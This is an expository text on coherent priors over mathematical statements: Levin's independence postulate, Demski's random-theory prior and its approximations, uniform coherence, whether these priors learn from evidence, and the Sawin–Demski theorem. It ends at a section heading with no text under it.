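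Levin proved that every completion of PA has infinite mutual information with Ω. Bienvenu and Porter extended this to all deep sets, with a proof that builds on the falling weights. For each n, we can compute a length at which the beginnings of completions have a total weight of at most 2^−n. Given n bits of Ω, a program can find a set of strings of that length that includes all these beginnings and has a total weight of at most about n² × 2^−n. Knowing this set, we can describe any string in it with about n − 2 log n fewer bits than without it. For n = 1,000, the reduction is about 980 bits, minus a constant, and it grows without limit as n does.

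Some completions don't let us compute Ω, however. Levin reports an observation by Andrei Muchnik, which implies that the only sequences we can compute from every completion are the computable ones. Levin explains that to extract the information in a stretch of a completion, we also need to know the stretch's complexity, which we generally can't compute.

### The Independence Postulate

Levin extends this theorem to a claim about what people can do by adding an assumption he calls the Independence Postulate. Under this postulate, if n bits of mathematics define a sequence X, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world, then I(X : Y) is less than n + k + c, for some small constant c. A short formula defines Ω, so no sequence that we could locate with finite instructions would have infinite information about Ω. If the postulate is true, no physical process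 yields a completion of PA, whether it involves machines, dice or mathematical insight.

Levin supports the postulate with the conservation laws. We explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones that are deterministic or random, and neither kind creates much information about a particular mathematical sequence. Unlimited information of this kind would therefore have to come from some elementary process with no further explanation. Levin concedes that nobody can rule out such a source, and compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat, which is also unprovable. Bienvenu and Porter take no position on whether the postulate is true, but note that the theorem is interesting without it.

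Someone who shares Gödel's hope can therefore accept Levin's theorem and reject the postulate. They would then have to believe that mathematical insight provides unlimited information about which programs halt.

### Output that a program can revise

M′1 and M′2 let a program fill in the list in any order, but they also give probability 0 to filling the whole list with a completion of PA. If a program fills in every location and never changes a bit, we can wait for each bit in turn and print the same list from left to right. The results about programs and coin flips, which apply to output that is final once it appears, therefore apply here too.

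M′3 does give some completions positive probability, because its programs can revise their output. One of these programs carries out Mercier and colleagues' construction, which adds sentences provisionally and revises the list when a refutation is found. The first n bits change fewer than 2^n times, so every bit settles. But M′3 also includes programs that revise their output for other reasons and any number of times, and as a whole it is not approximable.

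A prior over the completions of PA can therefore at best be approximable. The last section's mixture of completions, weighted by sentence length, is approximable because its estimates are revised only when a refutation requires it. Demski's random-theory prior is similar, but its sentences are drawn at random.

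## How does Demski's prior build a random theory?

Demski's random-theory prior builds a completion out of random sentences and tests each one for consistency before keeping it. We start with some axioms, such as those of PA, or with none, as Demski does. Then we repeat two steps forever:

- Draw a sentence at random from a grammar that favours short sentences.
- If the sentence contradicts the axioms and the sentences kept so far, discard it. Otherwise, keep it.

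P(S) is the probability that we ever keep S.

The draws are independent, and every sentence has a positive draw weight, the probability that it comes up on any one draw. Demski notes that a more structured source of sentences, such as one of the M′ priors, could replace the grammar, but considers that needlessly complicated.

The process never ends, but it settles any given sentence after finitely many draws. Suppose A and "not A" each have a draw weight of 1/1,000. The sentences we have kept are consistent, so we can always add at least one of A and "not A" without creating a contradiction. So until we keep one of them, each draw has at least a 1/1,000 chance of settling A. The chance that A is still unsettled after 10,000 draws is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

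Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, adapts the process to a mathematician who can keep only some of the language's sentences in mind. The process draws sentences at random with weights proportional to 2^−length, skips any that already follow from the ones it has kept, and halts when none are left to draw. Hahn thinks we could compute the resulting probabilities, but probably not quickly.

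### An example with six sentences

Suppose p and q are logically unrelated statements, and the grammar can produce only six sentences. It draws p with probability 1/4 and q with probability 1/4. It draws "not p", "not q", "p and q" and "not (p and q)" with probability 1/8 each.

If we draw p first, only q is still undecided. Drawing p again changes nothing, and we discard "not p" if we draw it. Drawing q or "p and q" makes q true, and these have a combined weight of 3/8. Drawing "not q" or "not (p and q)" makes q false, and these have a combined weight of 2/8. So q ends up true with probability (3/8)/(5/8) = 3/5.

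If we draw "not (p and q)" first, three possibilities remain: only p is true, only q is true, or neither is. The next sentence that makes a difference is p with probability 1/3, q with probability 1/3, "not p" with probability 1/6, or "not q" with probability 1/6. After "not p", q is still undecided, and it becomes true with probability 2/3 because we are twice as likely to draw q as "not q". The probability that only q is true is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 × 2/3 = 4/9. By symmetry, the probability that only p is true is also 4/9, which leaves 1/9 for neither.

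The table gives the chance of each outcome after each possible first draw.

| First draw | Chance of this draw | Both true | Only p | Only q | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/4 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 1/4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 0 |
| not p | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| not q | 1/8 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| p and q | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not (p and q) | 1/8 | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

To get the overall probabilities, we multiply each outcome by the chance of the first draw and add up the column:

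- P(p and q) = 1/4 × 3/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 + 1/8 = 17/40
- P(only p) = 1/4 × 2/5 + 1/8 × 2/3 + 1/8 × 4/9 = 43/180, and P(only q) is the same
- P(neither) = 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 1/9 = 7/72

The four outcomes have probabilities of 153/360, 86/360, 86/360 and 35/360, which add up to 1. P(p) is (153 + 86)/360 = 239/360, and so is P(q). P(p or q) is (153 + 86 + 86)/360 = 325/360. The sum rule holds, because P(p) + P(q) and P(p or q) + P(p and q) both equal 478/360.

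P(p) is about 0.66 because the grammar produces p twice as often as its negation, although nothing in logic favours p over "not p". Hahn points out that an isolated statement like p gets probability 1/2 if every sentence has the same weight as its negation.

### Why the prior is coherent

The sentences we have kept are consistent at every finite stage. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so the whole infinite collection is consistent too. With probability 1, it also contains either φ or its negation for every sentence φ. The process therefore produces a random completion, and every probability measure over completions assigns coherent probabilities to sentences.

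Demski checks the four rules directly:

- If A is refutable, we never keep it, so P(A) = 0.
- If A is provable, it never contradicts the sentences we have kept. We are certain to draw it eventually, and then we keep it, so P(A) = 1.
- If A implies B, then once we have kept A we can never keep "not B", so we eventually keep B. B therefore appears in every theory that contains A, and P(A) ≤ P(B).
- A random theory contains "A or B" exactly when it contains at least one of A and B, because "A or B" rules out keeping both negations. It contains "A and B" exactly when it contains both. P(A) + P(B) counts the theories that contain both twice, so it equals P(A or B) + P(A and B).

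The prior is also non-dogmatic. If the axioms do not refute S, we keep S whenever it is the first sentence we draw, so P(S) is at least the draw weight of S. Hahn asks for this property so that the prior never gives a negligible probability to a statement that might turn out to be true. In the example, "p and q" has a draw weight of 1/8 but a probability of 17/40, because a theory can also get it from p and q separately.

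The same bound applies to sentences that most mathematicians would reject. If PA is consistent, a random theory that starts from PA contains "PA is inconsistent" with probability at least that sentence's draw weight.

### Replacing the oracle with a time limit

No computer can run this process. A program can find a contradiction between a new sentence and the earlier ones by searching for a proof, but no program can always confirm that there is none. The process therefore needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle for the halting problem is enough, because we can ask it whether a program that searches for a contradiction ever stops.

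Demski's approximation replaces the oracle with a time limit. To estimate P(A), we build many random theories. While building theory number t, we spend t steps looking for a contradiction each time we draw a sentence, and keep the sentence if we find none. Once we have kept A or "not A", we start a new theory from scratch with a limit of t + 1 steps. The estimate is the fraction of theories that ended with A.

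This fraction converges to P(A), because every contradiction takes only a finite time to find. Within some fixed number of draws, the process with an oracle settles A at least 99% of the time. Some finite list of sentences contains all of these draws at least 99% of the time. The list has only finitely many contradictory combinations, so some time limit is long enough to find them all. With that limit or any longer one, a run matches a run with an oracle at least 98% of the time. We can replace 99% with any higher figure below 100%, and the runs with shorter limits become a vanishing share of the total.

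The argument shows that a long enough time limit exists, but not how long it is. No computable function of the sentences' length can bound the time needed to find a contradiction. If one could, we could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof up to the bound. A computable bound on the error would also make the prior computable, but no coherent prior that accepts PA is computable.

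The estimates can therefore mislead us for a long time. Suppose A is refutable, but the search doesn't find the refutation during the first million runs, and 60% of those runs end with A. Even if every later run ends with "not A", the estimate is still 0.06 after ten million runs.

Demski had described the difficulty three years before publishing the prior, in *prior over assertions* (Demski, 2009), a message to an online discussion group. Approximating Solomonoff's prior only requires adding weight, but weighting logical theories can also require removing it, because a theory that has made predictions may later turn out to be contradictory. Demski likens a theory to a machine that has no "halt" command but has a "self-destruct" command that withdraws all its output. The estimates still converge, because each theory can gain its weight only once and lose it only once.

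### What happens when the search finds a proof

When the search finds a new contradiction, the estimates change, but not as they would under conditioning. Suppose that in the six-sentence example the axioms refute "p and q", but only by a long proof. Until the search finds that proof, the approximation treats "p and q" as possible, and p has a probability of about 0.66.

Once the search can find the proof, every run proceeds as though "not (p and q)" had been the first draw. The last row of the table then gives p a probability of 4/9, or about 0.44. Conditioning the original probabilities on "not (p and q)" would instead give p a probability of 86/207, or about 0.42. The probability that neither statement is true is 0.11 with the new axiom and 0.17 with conditioning.

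*The Two-Update Problem Part 1* describes two ways to update on a sentence, adding it to the starting axioms and conditioning on it, which give different results. If p is an axiom in the example, q has probability 3/5. If we condition on p instead, q has probability 153/239, or about 0.64, because conditioning also counts the theories that include p for another reason, such as "p and q" being drawn first.

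We could remove the difference, at least for finitely many axioms, by defining the addition of an axiom as conditioning on it. According to the post, this misses the point because the approximation would still handle each newly discovered proof in a way that doesn't look like conditioning. Every other prior that the post's author and Garrabrant had devised did the same.

### The conjectured equivalence with M′2

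Demski's 2009 message asked whether a prior over theories would be equivalent to Solomonoff's. Another member of the group guessed that it would be, since a fixed program can translate logic programs into ordinary ones. Demski objected that ordinary programs have nothing that corresponds to a contradiction. M′2 has an equivalent of contradiction, because it discards any program that prints conflicting bits.

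Demski first turns the random-theory prior into a prior on bit sequences so that he can compare it with M′2. One symbol names the sequence, a second stands for adding a 0 to the front of a sequence, and a third stands for adding a 1. A sentence can then state that the sequence is 0011 followed by some remainder. The probability of that sentence is the probability that the sequence begins with 0011.

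Demski argues that M′2 dominates this prior because some program reads coin flips as a series of random sentences, derives their consequences and prints the corresponding pairs of locations and bits. If the sentences contradict each other, the program eventually prints conflicting pairs, and M′2 excludes it. This sketch has a gap because an endless series of random sentences almost surely includes some sentence and its negation, so M′2 would exclude nearly every run. The program could stop after finitely many sentences, but we would then need to show that stopping doesn't reduce the weight too much.

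In the other direction, first-order sentences can describe any computation, including those of the programs in M′2. But each bit of a program may take several symbols to write in logic. If each bit reduces the draw weight by a factor of 8 instead of 2, a program with weight 2^−100 becomes a sentence with weight 2^−300. A constant factor cannot make up for this, because the gap grows with the length of the program. Demski therefore proposes a weaker relation, exponential dominance, which requires fixed positive numbers a and b such that

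P(x) > a × Q(x)^b, for every x.

Under ordinary dominance, P needs at most a fixed number of extra bits of evidence to reach any conclusion that Q reaches, while under exponential dominance it may need a fixed multiple of the evidence that Q needs. If b is 3, a conclusion that requires 100 bits of evidence under Q may require 300 under P. Demski conjectures that M′2 and the random-theory prior are equivalent in this weaker sense, but says that the argument is not formal enough to be a proof.

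### Drawing programs instead of sentences

In 2014 Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant modified the prior to draw programs that print lists of sentences. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives the full construction. We draw a program by feeding coin flips to a universal machine, and read the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. We keep the list if all of it is consistent with the axioms and the lists we have already kept, and otherwise discard all of it. We then draw another program and repeat the process forever.

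Some programs print a single sentence, so the process still settles every sentence with probability 1, and the prior is coherent for the same reason as before. Each consistency check still takes one question to the oracle, even if the lists are infinite. We ask whether a program that generates all the lists in parallel and searches for a contradiction ever halts.

If a program of L bits prints only S, and the axioms do not refute S, then P(S) is at least 2^−L. The bound now depends on the sentence's complexity instead of its length. For example, the conjunction of the first million axioms of PA is extremely long, but a short program can print it.

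A single draw can also add all the axioms of PA. If we start with no axioms, PA is consistent, and a 10,000-bit program lists PA's axioms, then the prior gives the whole of PA a probability of at least 2^−10,000.

One could object that the original prior, in a suitable language, can achieve the same thing by drawing the single sentence "every sentence that program T prints is true", which is only slightly longer than T. *Why the Modified Demski Prior is Better than the Original* answers this with a program T that prints only theorems. The original prior might first draw "T prints at least one false sentence". This is consistent, because some structures contain numbers beyond the ordinary ones, and in such a structure T could print a false sentence at a step that corresponds to one of these extra numbers. If we keep this sentence, we have to discard "every sentence that T prints is true" when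 it comes up later.

In the modified prior, an earlier list can block T's list only by contradicting sentences that T prints. These are all theorems, so no consistent list contradicts them, and we are certain to draw T eventually and keep its whole list. The original prior also gives each of these theorems probability 1 in the limit, so the modified prior's advantage is in how its approximations behave before the limit.

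### Approximating the modified prior

Garrabrant and colleagues approximate the modified prior in stages. At stage n, we take 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each, run the universal machine on each string for 2^n steps, and list the sentences it prints for that string. We go through these lists in order and keep each one that passes a time-limited consistency check. The stage-n estimate, P_n(S), is the probability that the lists we keep include S.

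The consistency check rejects a set of sentences if it finds a short proof of a contradiction, or if it would reject the set both with some further sentence A added and with "not A" added. The second condition is needed because a set can be contradictory even when the shortest proof of this is slightly too long for the search. Adding A might then make a proof short enough to find, and so might adding "not A". Without the second condition, we would discard both and never settle A.

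Each stage is a finite computation, but the computations quickly become impractical as the stages advance. At stage 5 there are 32 strings of 32 bits, so an exact calculation has to cover 2^1,024 combinations.

As before, the estimates converge to the prior without a known error bound, but undetected contradictions are no longer the only reason. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* considers a simplified case in which we draw only one program and ignore all but the simplest contradictions. P(S) is then the probability that the program ever prints S. However long we run the programs, some that haven't printed S will print it later, and we can't calculate their total weight in advance.

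### Uniform coherence

An approximation can converge to a coherent prior and still be useless at every stage we could reach. Convergence only requires each sentence's probability to approach its value under the prior eventually, however long that takes. For example, the approximation could give the sentence D, "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7", a probability of 0.99 until it computes the digit, and then switch to the correct value of 0 or 1.

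*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Uniform Coherence 2*, a post from August 2015, instead considers whole sequences of sentences and compares stage n with the nth sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues later renamed this property inductive coherence. Their version applies to sequences in which some program prints the nth sentence within a time polynomial in n. An approximation is uniformly coherent if it meets three conditions for all such sequences:

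- The probability P_n of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
- If A_n provably implies A_(n+1) for every n, then P_n(A_n) converges.
- If, for every n, the axioms prove the statement "exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true", then P_n(A_n) + P_n(B_n) + P_n(C_n) tends to 1.

The 2015 post has no speed requirement. The sentence for time t is the latest one the program has finished printing, so a slower program gives the approximation more time per sentence.

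These conditions imply several other properties. For example, if a program quickly prints a sequence of theorems A_1, A_2 and so on, then P_n(A_n) tends to 1. This follows from the third condition with a fixed contradiction as both B_n and C_n, because the contradiction's probability tends to 0. It holds even if the shortest proof of A_n grows too fast for any search at stage n to find it.

A similar argument applies to pairs of provably equivalent sentences. If A_n and B_n are equivalent for every n, then exactly one of A_n and "not A_n" is true, and exactly one of B_n and "not A_n" is true. The sums P_n(A_n) + P_n(not A_n) and P_n(B_n) + P_n(not A_n) must therefore both tend to 1, so the difference between P_n(A_n) and P_n(B_n) tends to 0.

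A program can print the same sentence over and over, so the conditions also imply that P_n(S) converges for every fixed S and that the limiting probabilities are coherent in the ordinary sense.

The 2015 post left open whether any approximation meets the three conditions. Soon afterwards, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* proved that the program-drawing version does, and credited the result mainly to Fallenstein. The main step concerns a program that prints only theorems. If it has 100 bits, we expect 32 of the 2^105 random strings at stage 105 to begin with it. The chance that none does is about e^−32, or 1 in 80 trillion.

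Once we draw this program, we would reject its list only if the lists we kept earlier contradicted each other. For any particular earlier lists, a long enough search would have found that contradiction, and we would already have rejected one of those lists. The probability that we keep the list of theorems therefore tends to 1 as the search gets longer. When we keep it, we accept every sentence on it, including those whose own proofs we can't find.

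To prove the third condition, we apply this step to a program that prints "exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true" for each n. These sentences are all theorems, so we almost always keep them at late stages. We also draw programs that each print only one of A_n, B_n, C_n or their negations. A self-delimiting code can specify n in roughly 2 log n bits, so each of these programs has a probability of about 1/n², up to a constant factor. With 2^n draws, we are almost certain to get all of them. The consistency check makes us accept either A_n or "not A_n", and likewise for B_n and C_n. It also rules out simple contradictions, so we accept exactly one of the three. Their probabilities therefore add up to nearly 1.

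The second condition needs a different argument. If each A_n implies the next, then in any completion the sentences are either false up to some point and true from then on, or false forever. For each switching point, some program prints the negations before that point and the sentences from then on, and another program prints only negations. In the completions where one of these lists is right, we almost always keep it at late stages. P_n(A_n) therefore converges to the probability that a random completion contains at least one of the sentences.

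This proof does not work for the original prior, because a single sentence such as "T prints at least one false sentence" can block a claim about all of T's theorems. That leaves open whether another proof would work.

Uniform coherence constrains the total probability of a set of alternatives, but it doesn't determine how to divide that total among them. For example, the 10^(10^n)th decimal digit of π, which for n = 2 is the digit in D, has ten possible values. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the third condition extends to any fixed number of alternatives, so the ten estimates at stage n must add up to nearly 1 when n is large. But an approximation could satisfy this by always giving 7 a probability of 0.91 and each of the other digits 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues think a reasoner who cannot compute the digit should give D a probability of 10%, but they see no reason to expect this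 from every uniformly coherent approximation.

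## Do these priors learn from mathematical evidence?

We can compute the first million decimal digits of π, find that about a tenth of them are 7s, and use that frequency as the probability that a digit we can't compute is a 7. Mathematicians also let examples affect their confidence in conjectures. *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a summary of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the twin prime conjecture as an example. Whenever we find a pair of twin primes larger than any we have seen, our confidence in the conjecture should rise very slightly.

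An exact coherent prior that gives the axioms of PA probability 1 cannot learn from true statements about particular primes, because it gives them all probability 1 from the start. This evidence can only change an approximation that has not yet found the proofs. An exact prior can still learn about statements that the axioms leave open. To test this, we add a symbol φ for a property that no axiom mentions. The statements φ(1), φ(2), φ(3) and so on are then logically independent of each other, and we can see how evidence about single instances, frequencies or general laws changes the probabilities of the others.

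### Nine-tenths of 10^100 statements

Hahn's note lists four properties that a good prior on a finite set of sentences should have:

- A program can compute the prior from the set, and can quickly approximate the effect of conditioning on a new axiom.
- As the set grows to include the whole language, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which we add sentences.
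- A sentence of length n has probability at least 2^−n, unless coherence forces its probability to be 0.
- If we condition on a statistical statement, such as "90% of φ(1), ..., φ(N) are true", each instance gets a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

Hahn finds that the random-theory prior has the coherent limit and the lower bound of 2^−n, but is probably slow to compute and fails on statistical statements. Hahn credits Paul Christiano with noticing this failure.

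Let X be the statement "exactly 90% of φ(1), ..., φ(10^100) are true". Suppose we accept X and then build a random theory, using a grammar that draws each instance as often as its negation. Each instance we draw is true or false with equal probability until we have settled about 2 × 10^99 of them. About half of these are false, and X allows no more false instances, so the other 8 × 10^99 must be true.

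If the instances came up in a uniformly random order, each would be among the early ones with probability 0.2. Its probability of being true would be 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as it should be. But the grammar makes short sentences more likely. There are about 10^99 numbers with at most 99 digits and 9 × 10^99 with exactly 100. If shorter numbers always came up first, the fair flips would settle all the numbers with up to 99 digits and about a ninth of those with 100. An instance would then have probability 1/2 if its number had at most 99 digits and 17/18, or about 0.94, if it had 100, so the average would still be 0.9 but no instance would have that probability.

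Some very large numbers also have short descriptions. Hahn's example is

c = the whole-number part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π, reduced modulo 10^100.

We expect c to have about 100 digits, but a short sentence can refer to it by this formula, so φ(c) comes up early and gets a probability of about 1/2. Since nothing connects the formula to φ, the probability that c is an exception should be only a fifth of what the prior assigns.

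### Was that conditioning?

A commenter on the workshop results objected that Hahn had not conditioned on X. Conditioning means building theories without assuming X and then discarding those in which X is false. The commenter argued that all combinations of truth values for the instances are equally likely before we discard any theories. The combinations with exactly 90% of instances true remain equally likely afterward, so each instance gets a probability of 0.9.

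We can see the difference with three unrelated statements, a, b and c, and the statement q, "exactly one of a, b and c is true". If we settle a, b and c by fair coin flips and discard the outcomes in which q is false, each has probability 1/3. If we accept q first and then settle a, b and c in that order, a has probability 1/2, and b and c each have 1/4.

The reply was that the random-theory prior also draws statistical statements, and may draw them before most of the instances. Suppose we settle a, then q, then b and c, with a fair flip whenever both answers are still possible. We then condition on q in the ordinary way, by discarding the theories in which it is false. The probabilities are again 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c.

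With 10^100 instances, X is almost never true by chance. Fair coin flips make exactly 90% of the instances true with probability about 2^(−5.3 × 10^99), whereas a process that draws a 500-bit sentence with probability 2^−500 draws X first with at least that probability. The theories the commenter had in mind therefore have a negligible share of the weight, even after proper conditioning.

Demski defended the prior on other grounds, noting that Hahn's calculation covers only theories that settle the instances one at a time. The rule "φ(n) holds exactly when n is not divisible by 10" also makes X true, and Demski considered it much more probable than all of those theories.

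The draw weights support this. In Demski's grammar, the probability of writing a particular 100-digit number is 11^−101, or about 10^−105. A rule of 30 symbols, each with probability 1/10, has probability 10^−30, so it comes up about 10^75 times as often. The process would have drawn every rule of this length many times, and almost certainly kept some of them, long before it had settled 10^99 instances one at a time.

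If we condition on X, the probability of φ(1) therefore depends mostly on the short rules that make X true. A 100-bit rule outweighs the 500-bit sentence X by 2^400 to 1. These rules can give different answers. For example, X is true if φ(n) holds exactly when n is greater than 10^99, but then φ fails for all the small numbers, including 1. The probability of φ(1) need not be 0.9, but this is not always a fault. If we knew that φ followed a short rule and failed for just one number, that number would have a short description too, and we would be right to suspect numbers with short descriptions first.

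Hahn's figure of 1/2 is more accurate if we add X to the axioms. A very short sentence such as φ(1) is then likely to come up before any general rule, and a fair coin flip settles it. The short rules gain no advantage from making X true, because every theory now contains X.

### Data without a pattern

Christiano then considered a case that no simple rule fits. Suppose about 90% of a very large number of observed instances are true, and the instances come from a random source or a computation too complicated to reason about. We should then expect about 90% of the next 10^100 instances to be true. Christiano asked whether each of these would get probability 0.9, or whether those with short descriptions would stay closer to 1/2.

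Demski answered that partial theories can produce such frequencies without predicting each instance. Suppose a theory contains the sentence "φ(n) holds exactly when F(n) or G(n) holds", where F and G are two more properties that no axiom mentions. If F(n) and G(n) each have probability 1/2, φ(n) has probability 3/4, and longer combinations can come closer to 0.9. Demski granted that simpler instances might still be closer to 1/2.

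Even this theory does not give φ(n) a probability of 3/4, because the process can draw φ(n) before F(n) or G(n). Suppose that φ(n), F(n), G(n) and their negations are equally likely to be drawn, and that no other sentences matter. Three of the six possible first draws make φ(n) true, one makes it false, and the other two leave its probability at 1/2. The probability of φ(n) is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67.

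Even so, on data that are 90% true, such a theory has an average log loss of about 0.685 bits per instance, compared with one bit for fair flips. After a million observations, the evidence favours it by about 2^315,000 to 1, which is far more than enough to offset the length of the extra sentence. The theories in Hahn's calculation decide the early instances by fair flips, so they do just as badly when we condition on these data.

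The prior therefore moves away from 1/2 when we condition on the instances themselves, but Demski did not prove that it reaches 0.9. The conjectured equivalence with M′2 would not prove it either, because it allows the random-theory prior to lose a fixed multiple of the bits that M′2 loses. A predictor that uses the true frequency loses about 0.47 bits per instance. If the multiple is 3, the random-theory prior could lose 1.41 bits per instance indefinitely, which is more than the 1 bit lost by always predicting 1/2.

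### Hahn's three ideas for a repair

Hahn's note ends with three unfinished proposals. The first, suggested by Christiano, is to choose the coherent prior that maximises a function similar to entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when a sentence has probability 1/2. Hahn describes a naive version that weights each sentence's contribution by 2^−length.

That version has a similar fault. Suppose only the instances and their negations count, and X holds. At the maximum, the weight of an instance times the logarithm of its odds is the same for every instance. If a typical instance has odds of 9 to 1, one with twice the weight has odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, and one with four times the weight has a probability of about 0.63. The instances with the shortest descriptions again have the probabilities closest to 1/2.

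Hahn thought it more promising to change the statistical statement from "90% of the instances are true" to "an instance drawn at random by weight is true with probability 90%", and condition on that. Short instances have most of the weight, so their probabilities can't all stay near 1/2. The language has no way to refer to the weights, but Hahn thought we could add symbols for them, along with extra coherence rules.

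The remaining idea relies on compression. A series of independent instances that are true 90% of the time can be encoded in about 0.47 bits per instance. If we drew the sentences of the compressed code by fair coin flips and then decoded them, the instances would be true 90% of the time. The process would have to draw sentences in groups or favour sentences that express more, and Hahn thought this less likely to succeed.

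### Learning the bias of a coin

Suppose a coin comes up heads 30% of the time, and let S(n) mean that flip n is heads. No axiom mentions S. The universal prior M learns the bias of such a coin with finite total error. The random-theory prior that draws programs may not, even though it uses the same kind of machine. The argument for this compares the rates at which different programs lose weight, but its author calls it a proof sketch with a gap at the end.

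Some programs print S(n) or "not S(n)" for every flip, and each flip eliminates those that were wrong. A group of such programs does best if it always divides its weight 30 to 70 between heads and tails. Its average loss per flip is then

0.3 × log(1/0.3) + 0.7 × log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.88 bits.

After 999 flips, only about 2^−880 of the group's weight is left.

Other programs choose a number N and print nothing about the flips before N, so none of those flips can eliminate them. From flip N on, they print whatever a randomly chosen program would print. Their weight depends on K(N), the number of bits needed to specify N. For N = 1,000, the self-delimiting code from earlier takes 20 bits, so at flip 1,000 these first-time predictors have a weight of about 2^−20, up to a constant factor. They outweigh the programs that predict every flip by about 2^860 to 1. Even if the routine that skips the early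 flips takes 100 extra bits, the first-time predictors start to outweigh the other programs at around flip 135.

The first-time predictors have learned nothing from the earlier flips. If a random program is as likely to print S(1,000) as "not S(1,000)", they give heads a probability of 1/2 at flip 1,000, and a new group of first-time predictors does the same at flip 1,001.

The gap concerns programs that predict some of the earlier flips but not all. The author thought it very unlikely that these programs rescue the prior, but could not rule it out. A group of programs can learn only by making predictions that eliminate its worse members, and each elimination reduces the group's weight. It seems that a group could outweigh the first-time predictors only by making even fewer predictions than they do.

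The comparison also depends on how we update. The process in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* can start from any set of axioms, so we could add the 999 results as axioms. A program that prints nothing about those results then loses no weight, and the comparison applies.

If we condition on the results instead, the finished theory must contain all of them. When the first program we draw prints nothing about the 999 flips, later draws must determine them, and the chance that they get every flip right is again 2^−880, up to a constant factor. The first-time predictors now have the same loss as the others, and they also need the 20 bits that specify N.

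The prior learns the coin's bias if we condition on the flips. Some program of L bits turns fair coin flips into flips that are heads 30% of the time, and prints S(n) for heads and "not S(n)" for tails. We draw this program first with probability 2^−L, and if we do, we keep its whole list because no axiom constrains S. The prior therefore gives any series of results at least 2^−L times its true probability. This is dominance, so by the earlier bound, the expected total squared error stays finite however many flips we observe.

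This guarantee does not help with mathematical evidence. If S(n) describes the output of a computation that halts, the exact prior has nothing to learn. An approximation that finds a proof of the output treats the result much like a new axiom, and the first-time predictors are a problem for that kind of update.

Suppose a series of computations outputs 1 for a tenth of its inputs, and no fast method predicts the outputs with a lower average squared error than always answering 1/10. Always answering 1/10 has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always answering 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues want a good approximation to eventually assign probability 1/10 to the next output being 1, until it has the resources to compute that output. They do not expect inductive coherence alone to ensure this.

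A digit of π is an easier case because of symmetry. Only one of the ten possible digits can be correct, so a grammar that treats them alike gives each a probability of about 1/10 without learning from earlier digits. A computation that returns an error one time in ten has no such symmetry, so the prior has to learn its error rate from examples.

### Laws that never become certain

Let L now be the law "φ(n) holds for every n". As we confirm more instances, the probability of L approaches 1 only if the joint probability of those instances falls to the probability of L. Under the random-theory prior, the joint probability stays higher, because some theories contain every instance and also the negation of L.

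We can construct one with PA's consistency sentence: "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, and φ(n) holds exactly when n is less than every such number". If PA is consistent, it does not refute this sentence, and it proves for each particular n that no number up to and including n encodes such a proof. With PA, the sentence therefore implies φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and every other instance, but also that φ fails somewhere.

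The process draws this sentence first with some positive probability w, and no observed instance can count against it. The probability of L therefore never exceeds P(L)/(P(L) + w). This bound may be close to 1. For example, if L has a prior probability of 2^−20 and all theories of this kind together have 2^−30, the probability of L levels off at about 0.999.

If PA leaves Goldbach's conjecture undecided, checking more even numbers cannot change the probability that the exact prior assigns to it. That probability could stay near 1/2, because the conjecture and its negation are about equally long. An approximation can eliminate theories that put a counterexample at a particular number that has been checked, but no such check can eliminate a theory that implies only that a counterexample exists.

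Whether this is a fault depends on what we want the prior to represent. A prior over completions of PA may reasonably allow structures with extra numbers, where a law can fail even if it holds for every ordinary number. But Mercier and colleagues mention an empiricist view that no uncertainty about a law should remain once we have observed every individual in the sequence.

If we require this for laws of every form, we get the Gaifman condition, which no approximable prior that accepts PA can meet. A weaker requirement, that every true Π1 sentence approach probability 1, would already be useful. A theory's consistency is a Π1 sentence, so a reasoner who met this requirement would become increasingly confident in the consistency of any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

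### The Sawin–Demski theorem

MIRI's *New report* announces a theorem by Will Sawin and Demski, from a July 2013 workshop, about a drawback of this weaker requirement. If the probability of every true Π1 sentence approaches 1 and some plausible coherence properties hold, then some short, true Π2 sentences have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

We can prove a result of this kind with a sentence that refers to its own probability. The proof needs three assumptions:

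- A program computes an estimate P_t(S) for every sentence S at every stage t.
- For every true Π1 sentence S, P_t(S) tends to 1.
- If PA proves that A and B cannot both be true, and P_t(A) tends to 1, then P_t(B) tends to 0.

Gödel's method lets us write a sentence W that is equivalent in PA to "for every n there is a stage t after n at which P_t(W) is below 0.01". We can check each estimate by running the program, so W is a Π2 sentence.

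Suppose W is false. Then after some stage n, the estimate of W never falls below 0.01. The sentence "P_t(W) is at least 0.01 at every stage t after n" is therefore a true Π1 sentence, so its estimate tends to 1. But this sentence contradicts W, so the estimate of W must tend to 0 and eventually fall below 0.01 after stage n, contradicting the choice of n.

W is therefore true, and its estimate falls below 0.01 at infinitely many stages. If the estimate converges, its limit is at most 0.01. We can replace 0.01 with 10^−100 by adding only a few symbols to W, so short sentences can have such low probabilities.

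The result is troubling because probabilities are supposed to keep a reasoner who can't settle a sentence from being confident of the wrong answer. Here, the probability assigned to a true sentence keeps returning to a value as low as we like.

### Why convergence makes the requirement impossible

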